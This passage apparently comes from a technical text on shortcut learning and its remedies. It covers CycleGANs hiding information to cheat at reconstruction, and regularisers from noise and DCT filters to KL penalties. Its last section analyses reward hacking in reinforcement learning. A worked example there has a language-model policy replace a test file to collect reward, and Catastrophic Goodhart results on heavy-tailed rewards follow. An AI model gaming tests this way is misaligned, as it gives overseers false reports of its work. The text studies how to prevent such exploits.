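*Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection* (Löhdefink and Fingscheidt, 2022) compared many kinds and strengths of noise. Its model labels street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and trains on matched pairs, so reconstruction is an extra training task meant to improve the labelling. For each pixel, the model outputs 20 numbers, one per class, and the largest determines the label, so the other 19 can carry hidden information without changing it.

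The researchers compared two ways of corrupting these numbers before reconstruction. One adds Gaussian noise. The other, quantisation, rounds every number to one of a few evenly spaced levels. With 2 bits there are four levels, so small variations usually vanish. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged. They therefore treated rounding as if it left the numbers unchanged when they computed the weight updates.

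A network trained without any reconstruction reached a mean overlap of 40.2%. Adding the reconstruction cycle lowered this to 39.4% when the network could cheat at reconstruction. Two-bit rounding raised mean overlap to 45.1% and barely changed the quality of the reconstructions. One-bit rounding, which leaves only two levels, reduced mean overlap to 7.7%.

The results for Gaussian noise were much less regular. Across nine strengths, mean overlap ranged from 38.7% to 42.1% with no steady trend. It was highest with moderate noise, fell to 38.9% with somewhat stronger noise, and rose again to 41.9% with much stronger noise. Each setting has only one figure, so chance could account for most of these differences. The gain at 2 bits is clearer, but part of it came from four classes, including traffic signs and buses, that the network without reconstruction never detected. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt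 suspect that the low resolution of their images caused that failure, so the gain might be smaller at full resolution.

They attribute rounding's advantage to the limit it puts on how much information gets through. Another likely reason is that F can average out random noise when G repeats a faint signal across many pixels, whereas rounding removes the same small variation from every pixel.

### A frequency filter and a frozen denoiser

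Since the hidden signal is mostly in high frequencies, designers can also remove those frequencies. Utz and colleagues did this with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which is used in JPEG compression. The transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly across the image to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. They set the weights of the finest half to zero and converted the result back into an image. They used this filtered image only to compute the cycle loss, so the discriminators still received the full image and G still had to produce realistic texture.

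Utz and colleagues compared this filter with Gaussian noise and with a denoising network, which sits between the two generators and removes whatever looks like noise. They trained the denoiser beforehand to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, then froze its weights. If it could learn along with the generators, the cycle loss would train it to let the hidden signal through. *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs* (Porav, Musat and Newman, 2019) had introduced this use of a denoiser for turning daytime scenes into night scenes.

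The researchers built their CycleGAN to make training data. It turned artificial masks of ellipses into microscope images, and they paired each image with its reconstructed mask. They trained a separate network, StarDist, on these pairs and tested it on real images. A mask that contains nuclei missing from its image is a wrong label, so the exploit directly damages the training data.

The table gives StarDist's F1 scores in percent. F1 combines precision (the share of detected nuclei that are real) with recall (the share of real nuclei that are detected). The threshold is how much a detected nucleus must overlap a real one to count as correct. DSB contains varied nuclei from several organisms, while BBBC039 contains more uniform nuclei from a single experiment. Scores are averages over three runs.

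| Training method | DSB, threshold 0.5 | DSB, threshold 0.75 | BBBC039, threshold 0.5 | BBBC039, threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CycleGAN | 68.6 ± 4 | 43.3 ± 4 | 92.1 ± 4 | 77.3 ± 13 |
| DCT filter | 74.0 ± 1 | 67.4 ± 1 | 94.1 ± 1 | 85.7 ± 9 |
| Frozen denoiser | 74.7 ± 2 | 62.4 ± 7 | 90.3 ± 2 | 82.6 ± 10 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.3 ± 37 | 44.5 ± 36 | 79.1 ± 28 | 61.1 ± 52 |

On DSB, the filter mainly improved precision. At the lower threshold, precision rose from 74.3% to 94.0%, while recall fell from 63.7% to 61.1%. This fits the explanation, because a network trained on masks with too many nuclei would learn to detect nuclei that aren't there. On BBBC039, where the generators had hidden less information, most of the gain came from recall. Although G still didn't have to draw every nucleus in the original mask, the filter made the reconstructed mask agree with what G had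 drawn. That was enough for this purpose, but it wouldn't be if the image had to match the original mask.

The denoiser scored about as well as the filter at the lower threshold, although it only partly removed the hidden signal. Some nuclei still appeared in the reconstructed masks but not in the images, so a good score on the final task doesn't prove that the exploit is gone. Some of the signal may get through because the optimiser can trace the effect of G's output through the frozen denoiser and find signals that survive it. In principle, G could also evade the filter by moving its signal into the lower frequencies, but Utz and colleagues saw no hidden signal after training with the filter.

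Adding noise, by contrast, removed the hidden signal, judging by the close match between images and reconstructed masks, but it gave a lower average F1 than the unmodified model in three of the four comparisons.

### Why small noise penalises steep responses

Noise doesn't only drown a signal. It also changes which functions a network learns, and a short derivation shows how. Take a model f with a single numerical output, trained with squared error to predict y from an input x. At each step, add to every component of x independent noise with mean zero and a small variance σ². Near x the model is approximately

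f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x) + ½ εᵀH(x)ε

Here ε is the noise, the gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each component of the input, and H(x) contains the second derivatives, which describe how the function curves. Substituting this into the squared error, averaging over the noise and dropping terms smaller than σ² gives

average of (f(x + ε) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y)·tr H(x)

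where tr H(x) is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each component. The first term on the right is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty on the gradient, so it favours functions that respond gently to small changes in the input.

The third term is a problem because it has no lower bound. In *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) showed that, for training, the penalty reduces to a form with only first derivatives, which can't be negative. This works because a well-fitted model's errors, f(x) − y, average out to about zero around each input, so the third term does too. Training with small noise is then roughly the same as adding a regulariser R(f), equal to the average of ‖∇f(x)‖², with λ = σ².

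This explains why adding noise is a suitable remedy for CycleGAN's exploit. F needs a gradient of 50 to turn a difference of 0.01 in the map into a difference of 0.5 in the photograph, but a gradient of only 1 if the difference in the map is a visible 0.5. The penalty depends on the square of the gradient, so it is 2,500 times as large for the hidden signal. CycleGAN uses absolute rather than squared differences, and its noise isn't always small compared with the signal, so the derivation describes its behaviour only approximately.

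### Noise in the two-feature regression

The regression from the first section shows when noise removes a shortcut and when it merely spreads reliance around. The model predicts y = u by ŷ = a·u + b·s, where u is the intended feature and the cue s equals 2u throughout training. Let m be the average of u². If the designers add noise of variance σ² to the cue alone, the average loss becomes

m(a + 2b − 1)² + σ²b²

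Both terms are zero only at a = 1, b = 0. Any amount of noise on the cue therefore moves all the weight to the intended feature without reducing accuracy.

With equal noise on both features, the average loss is

m(a + 2b − 1)² + σ²(a² + b²)

which is a ridge penalty, a standard penalty on squared weights. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives b = 2a, and then

a = m / (5m + σ²), b = 2m / (5m + σ²)

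With m = 1 and very faint noise, a is about 0.2 and b about 0.4. Stronger noise shrinks both weights but never changes their ratio. Suppose u and s both average zero, and the cue stops working in use, so that s keeps its training spread but is unrelated to u. The average squared error is then (1 − 0.2)² + 4 × 0.4² = 1.28, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

Equal noise fails here because the cue is the stronger signal. If the cue were k times the intended feature instead of twice, equal noise would give b = ka, and the cue would contribute k² times as much to the prediction as the intended feature. At k = 2, it contributes four times as much. At k = 0.02, a faint cue like CycleGAN's hidden signal, it contributes 0.0004 times as much, so the shortcut is practically gone. Designers can therefore add equal noise everywhere when the cue is much fainter than the intended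 features, but otherwise they need to concentrate the noise on the cue. Some noise can still fall on the intended feature. With k = 2, noise with a standard deviation ten times larger on the cue than on the intended feature gives b = 0.02a.

Dropout, a common training technique, adds noise inside the network. At each step it sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. A network trained this way can't depend on any single internal value, but it can still use a shortcut. If dropout removes each of the two features in the regression half the time, the best weights (again with m = 1) are a = 1/3 and b = 1/6. Since s = 2u, the two features then contribute equally. Dropout spreads the prediction over whatever features are available, whether or not the designers intended the network to use them.

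### How much information survives the noise

Noise makes a hidden signal less reliable, but a network can compensate by repeating the signal and averaging. Information theory gives an upper limit on what can get through. If a signal has standard deviation S and independent Gaussian noise has standard deviation N, each value can carry at most

C = ½ log₂(1 + S²/N²) bits

For example, if the hidden signal is 0.02 and the noise is 0.06, the level that Bashkirova and colleagues used, then S²/N² is 1/9 and C is about 0.076 bits per value. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, which together could carry about 15,000 bits. Specifying the position of one pixel takes 16 bits, so this would be enough to record the positions of more than 900 trees.

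Nobody measured this in a trained CycleGAN. The limit assumes ideal coding across the whole image, and the generators may not find a code nearly as good. But the cycle loss still rewards every bit that gets through, because it still penalises any error in the reconstruction. The generators can also strengthen the signal. If G doubled it to 0.04, the limit would rise to about 52,000 bits, and only the discriminators would discourage this. Tripling the noise to 0.18 would lower the limit for the original signal to about 1,700 bits, but noise of that strength, about 23 brightness levels, starts to damage the visible map as well.

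For this reason, testing the repaired model with the same noise isn't enough. Designers should also round its maps to the permitted colours, or compress them, and see whether the reconstruction gets much worse.

### Noise against shortcuts in recent work

Input noise gets little attention in recent research on shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), a benchmark study, includes label noise in its overview of remedies, but that method randomly changes some of the training answers rather than hiding a cue in the input. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of how vision models identify the camera behind a picture, lists restyled images, reweighted examples and additional classification heads among the existing remedies, but not additive noise. This omission is a little surprising, since some of the traces a camera leaves in its pictures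 may be faint enough for noise to hide. The CycleGAN experiments remain better evidence for input noise than anything in these two overviews.

### Costs and conditions of failure

Noise and filters remove fine detail whether or not it belongs to the exploit. The DCT filter also blurs small bright spots inside the nuclei, which Utz and colleagues accepted because a mask doesn't need them. A filter would be a poor choice if the model had to recognise those spots. Heavy noise does similar damage. The strongest Gaussian noise that Löhdefink and Fingscheidt tried made the mean squared error of the reconstructions about 4.6 times as large as without noise. Some of that increase comes from the intended loss of hidden information, but the error alone doesn't show how much.

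Training also takes longer because a network needs to see many more samples to average over the noise, as Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) pointed out in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*. Bishop (1995) argued in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* that an explicit regulariser is preferable to noise for most practical applications. A gradient penalty has the same effect on average and doesn't add randomness to each step, though it takes extra computation in a large network.

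The randomness seems to have been a serious problem for the cell images. Utz and colleagues think that noise made the contest between generators and discriminators less stable, so some runs produced poor images. An F1 of 50.3 ± 37 over three runs could come from two runs near 72 and one near 8. In that case, noise would usually have worked about as well as the other remedies but occasionally ruined the model. Designers who use noise should train several times and discard the failures, using data separate from the final test set to identify them.

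Noise can't hide a cue that is spread over a large area. Suppose water fills half of a 256 by 256 photograph, and the designers add independent noise with a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels to every pixel. Averaged over the 32,768 pixels of water, the noise shifts the background colour by only about a third of one level. But it would hide the outline of a beak a few pixels wide. The background would then be a more reliable cue than the bird, so the classifier would rely on the shortcut even more.

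## Penalising weights and features in supervised learning

For cues that noise can't hide, such as a watery background, designers can try a regulariser R with strength λ. The most common regularisers depend only on the size of the weights, not on which features the designers intended, so their effect on a shortcut depends on whether the shortcut needs larger weights than the intended solution.

### Four penalties

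In a linear model, each feature i has one weight βᵢ, and the prediction is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The ridge penalty, also called L2, is the sum of the squared weights:

R = Σᵢ βᵢ²

Squaring makes one large weight cost more than two weights of half the size, so ridge spreads weight over features that carry the same information. The lasso penalty, or L1, adds up the absolute values instead:

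R = Σᵢ |βᵢ|

Splitting a weight in two does not reduce the lasso penalty. Lasso tends to set many weights to exactly zero and to keep the features that change the prediction most per unit of weight.

The other two penalties need information from the designers. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, proposed expert yielded estimates (EYE) for medical models, which doctors are more likely to trust if they rely on established risk factors. An expert lists the features known to matter. If K is the sum of the squared weights on these known features, and A is the sum of the absolute weights on all the others, then

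R = A + √(A² + K)

When a known feature and another feature carry the same information on the same scale, EYE puts all the weight on the known one.

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, adjust the penalty to how much each feature really affects the answer. In the linear form that Hong and colleagues tested, it is

R = Σᵢ βᵢ² / |TEᵢ|

where TEᵢ is the estimated treatment effect of feature i on the right answer. (The treatment effect in the section on diagnosis was the effect on the model's output.) The background's true effect on the kind of bird is zero, so a good estimate makes its weight extremely expensive.

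### The two-feature regression under each penalty

In the regression with y = u and s = 2u, every pair of weights with a + 2b = 1 fits the training data perfectly. A very weak penalty barely disturbs the fit, so training ends at the pair with the smallest R. Ridge gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the same weights that faint, equal noise produced. Lasso gives a = 0 and b = 0.5, because R is 0.5 for the pure shortcut and 1 for the intended solution.

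The table gives the average squared error once the cue stops working, which is (1 − a)² + 4b² under the same assumptions as in the section on noise. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the cue halved before training, which gives it the same variance as u. For EYE, the expert has listed u as known. For the causal-effect penalty, the designers have entered effects of 1 for u and 0.001 for s.

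| Penalty | Weights on u and s | Error in use | Weights after rescaling | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.2 and 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lasso | 0 and 0.5 | 2 | any split that adds up to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| EYE | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.72 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Causal-effect | 0.996 and 0.002 | 0.00003 | 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.000002 |

Ridge and lasso do worse than always predicting zero, which gives an error of 1. Both favour the cue because its values are larger, so changing the units alone can change the result. EYE also leaves a good deal of weight on the cue until the cue is rescaled, even though the right feature is on its list.

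A stronger ridge penalty hardly helps. Like stronger noise, it leaves the ratio of the weights unchanged. The lowest error on the original scale is 0.94, at λ = 12, where the weights are 0.06 and 0.12 and the model barely responds to either feature.

### When the cue is imperfect

Real cues usually disagree with the intended features now and then. Suppose that s = 2u + v, where v is independent noise with a variance of 0.01. The correlation between s and u is still 0.999, but the average training loss is now

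(a + 2b − 1)² + 0.01b²

and only the intended solution brings it to zero. With enough data and training, a regression without any penalty will find that solution. Ridge gives

b/a = 2λ / (0.01 + λ)

so reliance on the cue is zero without a penalty and rises with λ. At λ = 0.01 the two weights are already equal, at about 0.33 each.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a general version of this for linear models with many features. They measured reliance on the cue by replacing an example's intended features with unrelated ones, keeping its cue, and computing how the model's output varied with the original answer. With no penalty, the expected reliance is zero. They also proved that at the λ with the lowest error on ordinary test data, reliance is still rising with λ. The cue helps prediction as long as conditions stay the same, so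 designers who tune λ for accuracy on ordinary test data will accept some reliance on it.

Leaving out the penalty doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bombari and Mondelli showed that, even without an added penalty, a simplified model of large networks behaves like ridge regression with a penalty strength that depends on the network's size.

### Known concepts, unknown concepts and shortcuts

Hong and colleagues studied the more realistic case in which designers know only some of the intended features. They divide features into shortcuts, known concepts and unknown concepts. Known concepts are measured causes of the answer, such as a bird's beak and wings. Unknown concepts also cause the answer, but nobody has labelled them. One network predicts the known concepts from the image, and another, pretrained on other data, supplies a mixture of unknown concepts and shortcuts. A linear model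 combines the outputs of both networks, and the ridge and lasso penalties apply only to its weights on the mixture.

According to their first proposition, lasso and EYE can increase the weight on a shortcut, while ridge and the causal-effect penalty never do. The claim about ridge is wrong as stated, because ridge raises the cue's weight from zero to 0.33 in the example with s = 2u + v. The proof shows that ridge shrinks certain combinations of the weights, but an individual weight can still grow when a combination shrinks.

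The second proposition gives conditions for removing the shortcut completely. It covers one known concept C, one unknown concept U, and a shortcut that is an exact combination of them:

S = δ_c·C + δ_u·U

When both δs are positive and both concepts raise the answer, one unit of weight on the shortcut replaces δ_c units on C and δ_u units on U. If lasso penalises all three weights, using the shortcut does not reduce the penalty as long as δ_c + δ_u is at most 1. (In the two-feature regression the corresponding number was 2, and lasso selected the cue.) Ridge never removes the shortcut completely in this case, because moving a little weight onto it always lowers the sum of squared weights. The causal-effect penalty removes it only in the limit, as the shortcut's estimated effect approaches zero.

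Hong and colleagues recommend standardising all features to mean zero and variance one because they say δ_c + δ_u then equals 1. This isn't true in general. If the two concepts are uncorrelated, the squares of δ_c and δ_u add up to 1, so δ_c + δ_u can be as high as 1.41. Standardising is still sensible, but it doesn't protect against a shortcut that summarises several intended features at once.

### Results on synthetic data

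The synthetic experiments used the answer

Y = 4C₁ − ½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂

and three versions of the shortcut. In each case the shortcut was random in the test data.

Every penalty worked when the shortcut was 1.5C₁ − ½C₂, which depends only on known concepts. Ridge and lasso did not penalise the known concepts, so the model could use them in place of the shortcut without incurring a penalty.

When the shortcut was −½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, ridge, lasso and EYE all failed, and made the model rely on it more. Y equals 4C₁ + S exactly, so the shortcut can replace both unknown concepts. After standardising, the shortcut needs a weight of about 2.3, whereas the two unknown concepts need weights of 1 and 2. The lasso penalty is therefore about 2.3 for the shortcut and 3 for the intended solution, so lasso put all the weight on the shortcut. Ridge divided the weight between them.

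The same three penalties failed when the shortcut was the answer itself plus some random noise.

In the experiment mentioned in the section on diagnosis, Hong and colleagues raised the correlation between the shortcut and an unknown concept. The table shows some of their mean squared errors on test data. Training errors were practically zero throughout.

| Correlation in training | No penalty | Lasso | Ridge | EYE | Causal-effect |
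|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.756 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.197 | 0.000 |
| 0.15 | 0.550 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 1.575 | 0.000 |
| 0.33 | 0.332 | 0.000 | 1.318 | 4.301 | 0.000 |
| 0.41 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1.480 | 5.891 | 0.000 |

At a correlation of only 0.15, ridge was slightly worse than no penalty, and EYE was nearly three times as bad. Lasso did not become worse than no penalty until the correlation reached 0.41. EYE may have done worst because it also penalises the known concepts, which further favours moving weight to the shortcut.

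The causal-effect penalty succeeded everywhere because Hong and colleagues entered the effects by hand: 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else. The shortcut's weight was therefore penalised a thousand times as heavily as any other. It was reasonable to test the penalty separately from the problem of estimating effects, but designers who already know which feature is the shortcut could delete it.

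The good results also depended on the model being linear. When the researchers switched to a neural network and penalised its first layer, regularisation stopped working even for the shortcut that depended only on known concepts, probably because later layers can amplify any small signal the first layer lets through.

### Results on images, sentences and hospital records

Hong and colleagues also tested the penalties on three real datasets. One of them, Colored-MNIST, consists of handwritten digits to be classified as 0–4 or 5–9. The digit's colour always matched the answer in the training data, and this match was reversed in the test data. The penalties worked well at a suitable strength. However, the known concepts came from a network trained on digits with random colours, so they already contained most of the information needed to do the task without relying on colour.

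In MultiNLI, the model reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Words such as "not" signalled a contradiction in training and the opposite in the test. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced reliance on these words but also damaged the predictions. On both datasets, every penalty except the causal-effect one pushed the weights on unknown concepts close to zero but left the weights on the shortcuts free to vary, so these penalties suppressed intended features more reliably than shortcuts.

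The third dataset, MIMIC-ICU, contains hospital records, from which the model predicts how long a patient will stay in intensive care. The researchers added ten artificial shortcuts derived from the length of stay, and the penalties had difficulty removing them. They had no pre-trained network to supply concepts, so they classed a variable as a known concept if its correlation with the length of stay was above 0.1. This rule is risky to copy because a strong shortcut would easily pass it.

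### Estimating causal effects instead of entering them

Designers have to estimate the effects, which is hardest when the shortcut is most predictive of the answer. Kumar and colleagues compared two estimators on a cue whose true effect was zero, varying how often the cue agreed with the answer or with another feature related to it. On artificial sentences where an unrecorded factor influenced both the cue and the answer, the estimates were −0.01 and 0.06 when there was no correlation, but 0.67 and 0.70 when the agreement was 99%. Even with no unrecorded factors, the better estimator gave 0.15 at 99% agreement.

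Kumar and colleagues proved that in a simple linear setting the estimates need only rank the features correctly, up to a constant factor. Their proof also fixes the overall size of the weights, which the two-feature regression does not. In that regression, estimates of 1 for u and 0.7 for s rank the features correctly, but the weak penalty gives weights of 0.26 and 0.37 and an error of 1.09. This is better than ridge's 1.28 but worse than predicting zero.

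For neural networks, their method penalises outputs instead of weights. It changes one attribute of an input, measures how much the model's output changes, and penalises the squared difference between that change and the estimated effect. Training therefore requires a label for each attribute and an edited copy of the input. They used GPT-3 to rewrite the race-specific wording in a set of tweets where the author's race was correlated with the sentiment.

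This version worked better than the estimates would suggest. Across artificial sentences, digits and tweets, it generally made the model's output depend less on the cue than any competing method did, at similar or better accuracy. A rival trained directly on edited copies of the tweets was more accurate, but its output depended on race even more than an ordinary classifier's did. The method has no guarantee when the answer causes the input, as is arguably the case for a disease and the marks it leaves on an X-ray.

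### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, blame some shortcuts on the usual loss for classifiers. For an answer y of +1 or −1 and a model score ŷ, that loss is log(1 + exp(−yŷ)). The pull it exerts on the score has strength

1 / (1 + exp(yŷ))

which is 0.5 at a score of zero but less than 0.007 once the score is 5 in the right direction. If the cue alone takes most examples to a score of 5, those examples contribute almost nothing to further learning, and the model has little reason to learn the intended features. The researchers call this gradient starvation. In a small example, neither ridge nor dropout prevented it.

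Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the scores:

loss = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢŷᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ ŷᵢ²

With λ = 0.1, for instance, the best score for a correctly classified example is about 1.6, or a probability of 84%. The pull from such an example is still 0.16, so the model can keep learning from it.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored-MNIST in which the colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling 68.4%. The same network trained on grey digits, which serves as a control run, reached 73.0%. (A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so no model could expect more than 75%.)

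The repaired model had still learned the colour. On coloured images without a digit, its accuracy was as low as the ordinary model's, at 9.4%, but it was much less confident. When a digit was present, the digit's shape outweighed the colour. The repaired model would therefore fail an acceptance test that allows the colour no more influence than a placebo, although it might be good enough in use.

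CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, provided a more natural test. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. A loss that uses group labels reached 87.8% on the worst group, so spectral decoupling achieved most of that gain without using group labels in its loss.

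Both results needed careful tuning. The researchers chose the settings for Colored-MNIST on the test data, which was standard for that benchmark, but they acknowledge that this isn't realistic. For CelebA they used a variant with four adjustable numbers, which designers wouldn't know how to set without examples in which the cue misleads.

The two-feature regression also shows that the penalty in spectral decoupling can't, even in principle, favour one of two features that always agree. Because it penalises the score, it depends only on the prediction, so every pair of weights with the same a + 2b gets the same penalty. If training starts from zero, each step changes b twice as much as a, so the weights end up in the same ratio as under ridge. Spectral decoupling can still help a model learn the intended features when they explain examples that the cue gets wrong.

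### Penalising the response to marked regions

If designers can point to the cue, they can penalise it directly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask people to mark the parts of each input that shouldn't matter. They then train the model with

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p_nk)² + λ₂ · (sum of squared weights)

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers. A_nd is 1 if someone has marked pixel d of example n and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the probability the model gives to class k. The middle term is large if a small change to a marked pixel would change the model's probabilities. Adding small noise to the inputs acts as a similar penalty, but on every pixel that receives the noise.

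Wang and colleagues point out that in a linear model this becomes a ridge penalty on the marked features alone. Marking s in the two-feature regression therefore gives the intended solution exactly, whatever the scale of the cue. Unlike in the failures that Hong and colleagues found, the designers here have marked the shortcut and left the intended features unpenalised.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on digits with a small grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. When they marked the patches, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as when the network was trained on digits without patches. In a second experiment, they added irrelevant measurements of iris flowers to data on breast tumours. An ordinary network's accuracy dropped from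 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, but the penalised network did almost equally well with and without them.

People don't need to mark every example. On a set of tiny coloured images, marking about 1,000 examples (5% of the data) was enough to change which rule the network learned. Fifty were enough if every training step included some of them.

The researchers also tried the penalty without marking features in advance. They trained one network, marked the features it responded to most strongly, and trained a second to avoid them. On the digits with patches, the second network already recovered the baseline accuracy. Someone still has to inspect the networks and choose between them, because if the first relied on the intended features, the procedure would steer the second away from them.

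The penalty measures only the response to small changes. A network could give one output for all light greys and another for all dark greys, switching abruptly at some middle shade. Its gradient would be close to zero for most patches, even though it still used their shade. Cues with no fixed place, such as the overall style of a photograph or the length of an answer, are also hard to mark.

### Setting the strength

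Some reliance on the cue raises accuracy on ordinary test data, so designers need another way to choose λ. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equally large. In their tests, a λ₁ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger one left the network no better than random guessing.

Other penalties may be more sensitive to the strength chosen. Hong and colleagues describe strengths from 0.0001 to 0.1 as workable, yet raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.1 on Colored-MNIST improved the AUC by nearly 0.9. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so it can't exceed 1. Designers who can collect or construct a few examples in which the cue misleads should use some to set the strength and keep the rest for the acceptance test.

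The penalty is probably too weak if the cue's treatment effect on the output is about the same as without a penalty and accuracy is still low where the cue misleads. It is too strong if accuracy falls well below the control run in every group, including those where the cue agrees with the answer, or if the outputs hardly vary between inputs.

Designers can test whether any penalty strength will work by measuring the effects of the cue and the intended features at several strengths. If the cue's effect falls while the effect of the intended features holds steady, some strength will probably work. If both fall together, as they do under ridge in the two-feature regression, the penalty isn't separating them, and designers need a different penalty or different data.

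## Limiting how a policy changes in reinforcement learning

Designers of a language model can rarely identify the weights or features behind an exploit, so in reinforcement learning they usually penalise changes in the model's behaviour, most often with the KL penalty. They expect this to help because the reference model, normally the policy before reinforcement learning, seldom used the exploit, and because a reward model is most accurate on outputs like those it was trained on.

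### The KL penalty and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of output y under the reference model, π(y) its probability under the policy in training, and r(y) its reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy makes rare outputs common. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Training with a KL penalty maximises

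Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where β is the strength of the penalty, like λ in earlier sections.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is optimal when π equals π*, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The optimal policy therefore multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

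Suppose that, before training, the programmer from the first section replaces the test file with probability 0.0009. This exploit earns a reward of 1, while each honest attempt earns 0.2 because it passes a fifth of the tests. With β = 0.2, the exploit's weight is 0.0009 × exp(5) = 0.134 and the weight of the honest attempts is 0.9991 × exp(1) = 2.716, so the exploit's share is 4.7%. With β = 0.1, the weights are 19.8 and 7.4, and the exploit's share is 73%. With β = 0.05, its share is above 99.9%.

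The share changes so quickly because β is inside an exponent. The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(0.8/β), which is 55 at β = 0.2 and 2,981 at β = 0.1. A designer who finds few exploits at one setting can't assume a slightly weaker penalty is nearly as safe.

The same penalty also slows desirable learning, because it depends only on an output's original probability and its reward. If the rare output were a correct solution instead of an exploit, β = 0.2 would still hold it at 4.7%.

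An exploit spreads less when the model can already solve some of the problems. Suppose that 5% of the original attempts are correct and earn the full reward of 1. The optimal policy then multiplies their probability by the same factor as the exploit's, so the exploit's share can't exceed 0.0009/0.0509, or 1.8%, however small β is. On problems that the model can't solve, the exploit is the only way to earn a high reward, and its share depends on β.

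These figures describe the optimum, and training may stop well short of it. The policy also has to produce the exploit before training can reward it. With 256 outputs per step, a probability of 0.0009 means about one exploit every four steps, which is probably often enough for training to make it more common.

### Early results with over-optimised reward models

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score began to fall once the KL divergence grew too large, which gave early support for limiting it. But in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) cite the same work for the finding that a KL penalty slows training and may not improve performance.

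Some developers have since dropped the penalty for tasks where a program checks the answers. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two language models from 2025, did so, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it to stabilise training. Dropping the penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or from another language model acting as a judge, because these are easier to exploit.

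### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

Limiting the KL divergence caps the reward a policy can gain by exploiting errors in the proxy reward only if very large errors are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the case where such errors are too common. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

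Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and that the extreme rewards are all errors. A policy could produce outputs with rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behave like the reference model. The average reward for those outputs is 1,500, so the policy's average reward rises by about 15, with a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.15 nats. A second policy could produce outputs with rewards above a million in 0.001% of cases. Its average reward also rises by about 15, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. In both cases, the quality of nearly all outputs is unchanged.

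Kwa and colleagues proved the general result that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If true quality is light-tailed, its average under that policy stays at about the reference model's level. This cannot happen with a light-tailed reward. For example, if the probability of a reward above t were exp(−t), raising the average reward by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 12 nats.

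The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow. A bounded reward also prevents this particular failure. The programmer's reward can't exceed 1, so an exploit can raise the average much only by becoming common, which increases the KL divergence.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights, looked light-tailed: their rewards for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a normal distribution. The researchers then searched for texts with unusually high rewards. The best one scored only 1.9 points above Llama's average, and Llama was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But the search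 covered only a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and reward models have changed since 2024.

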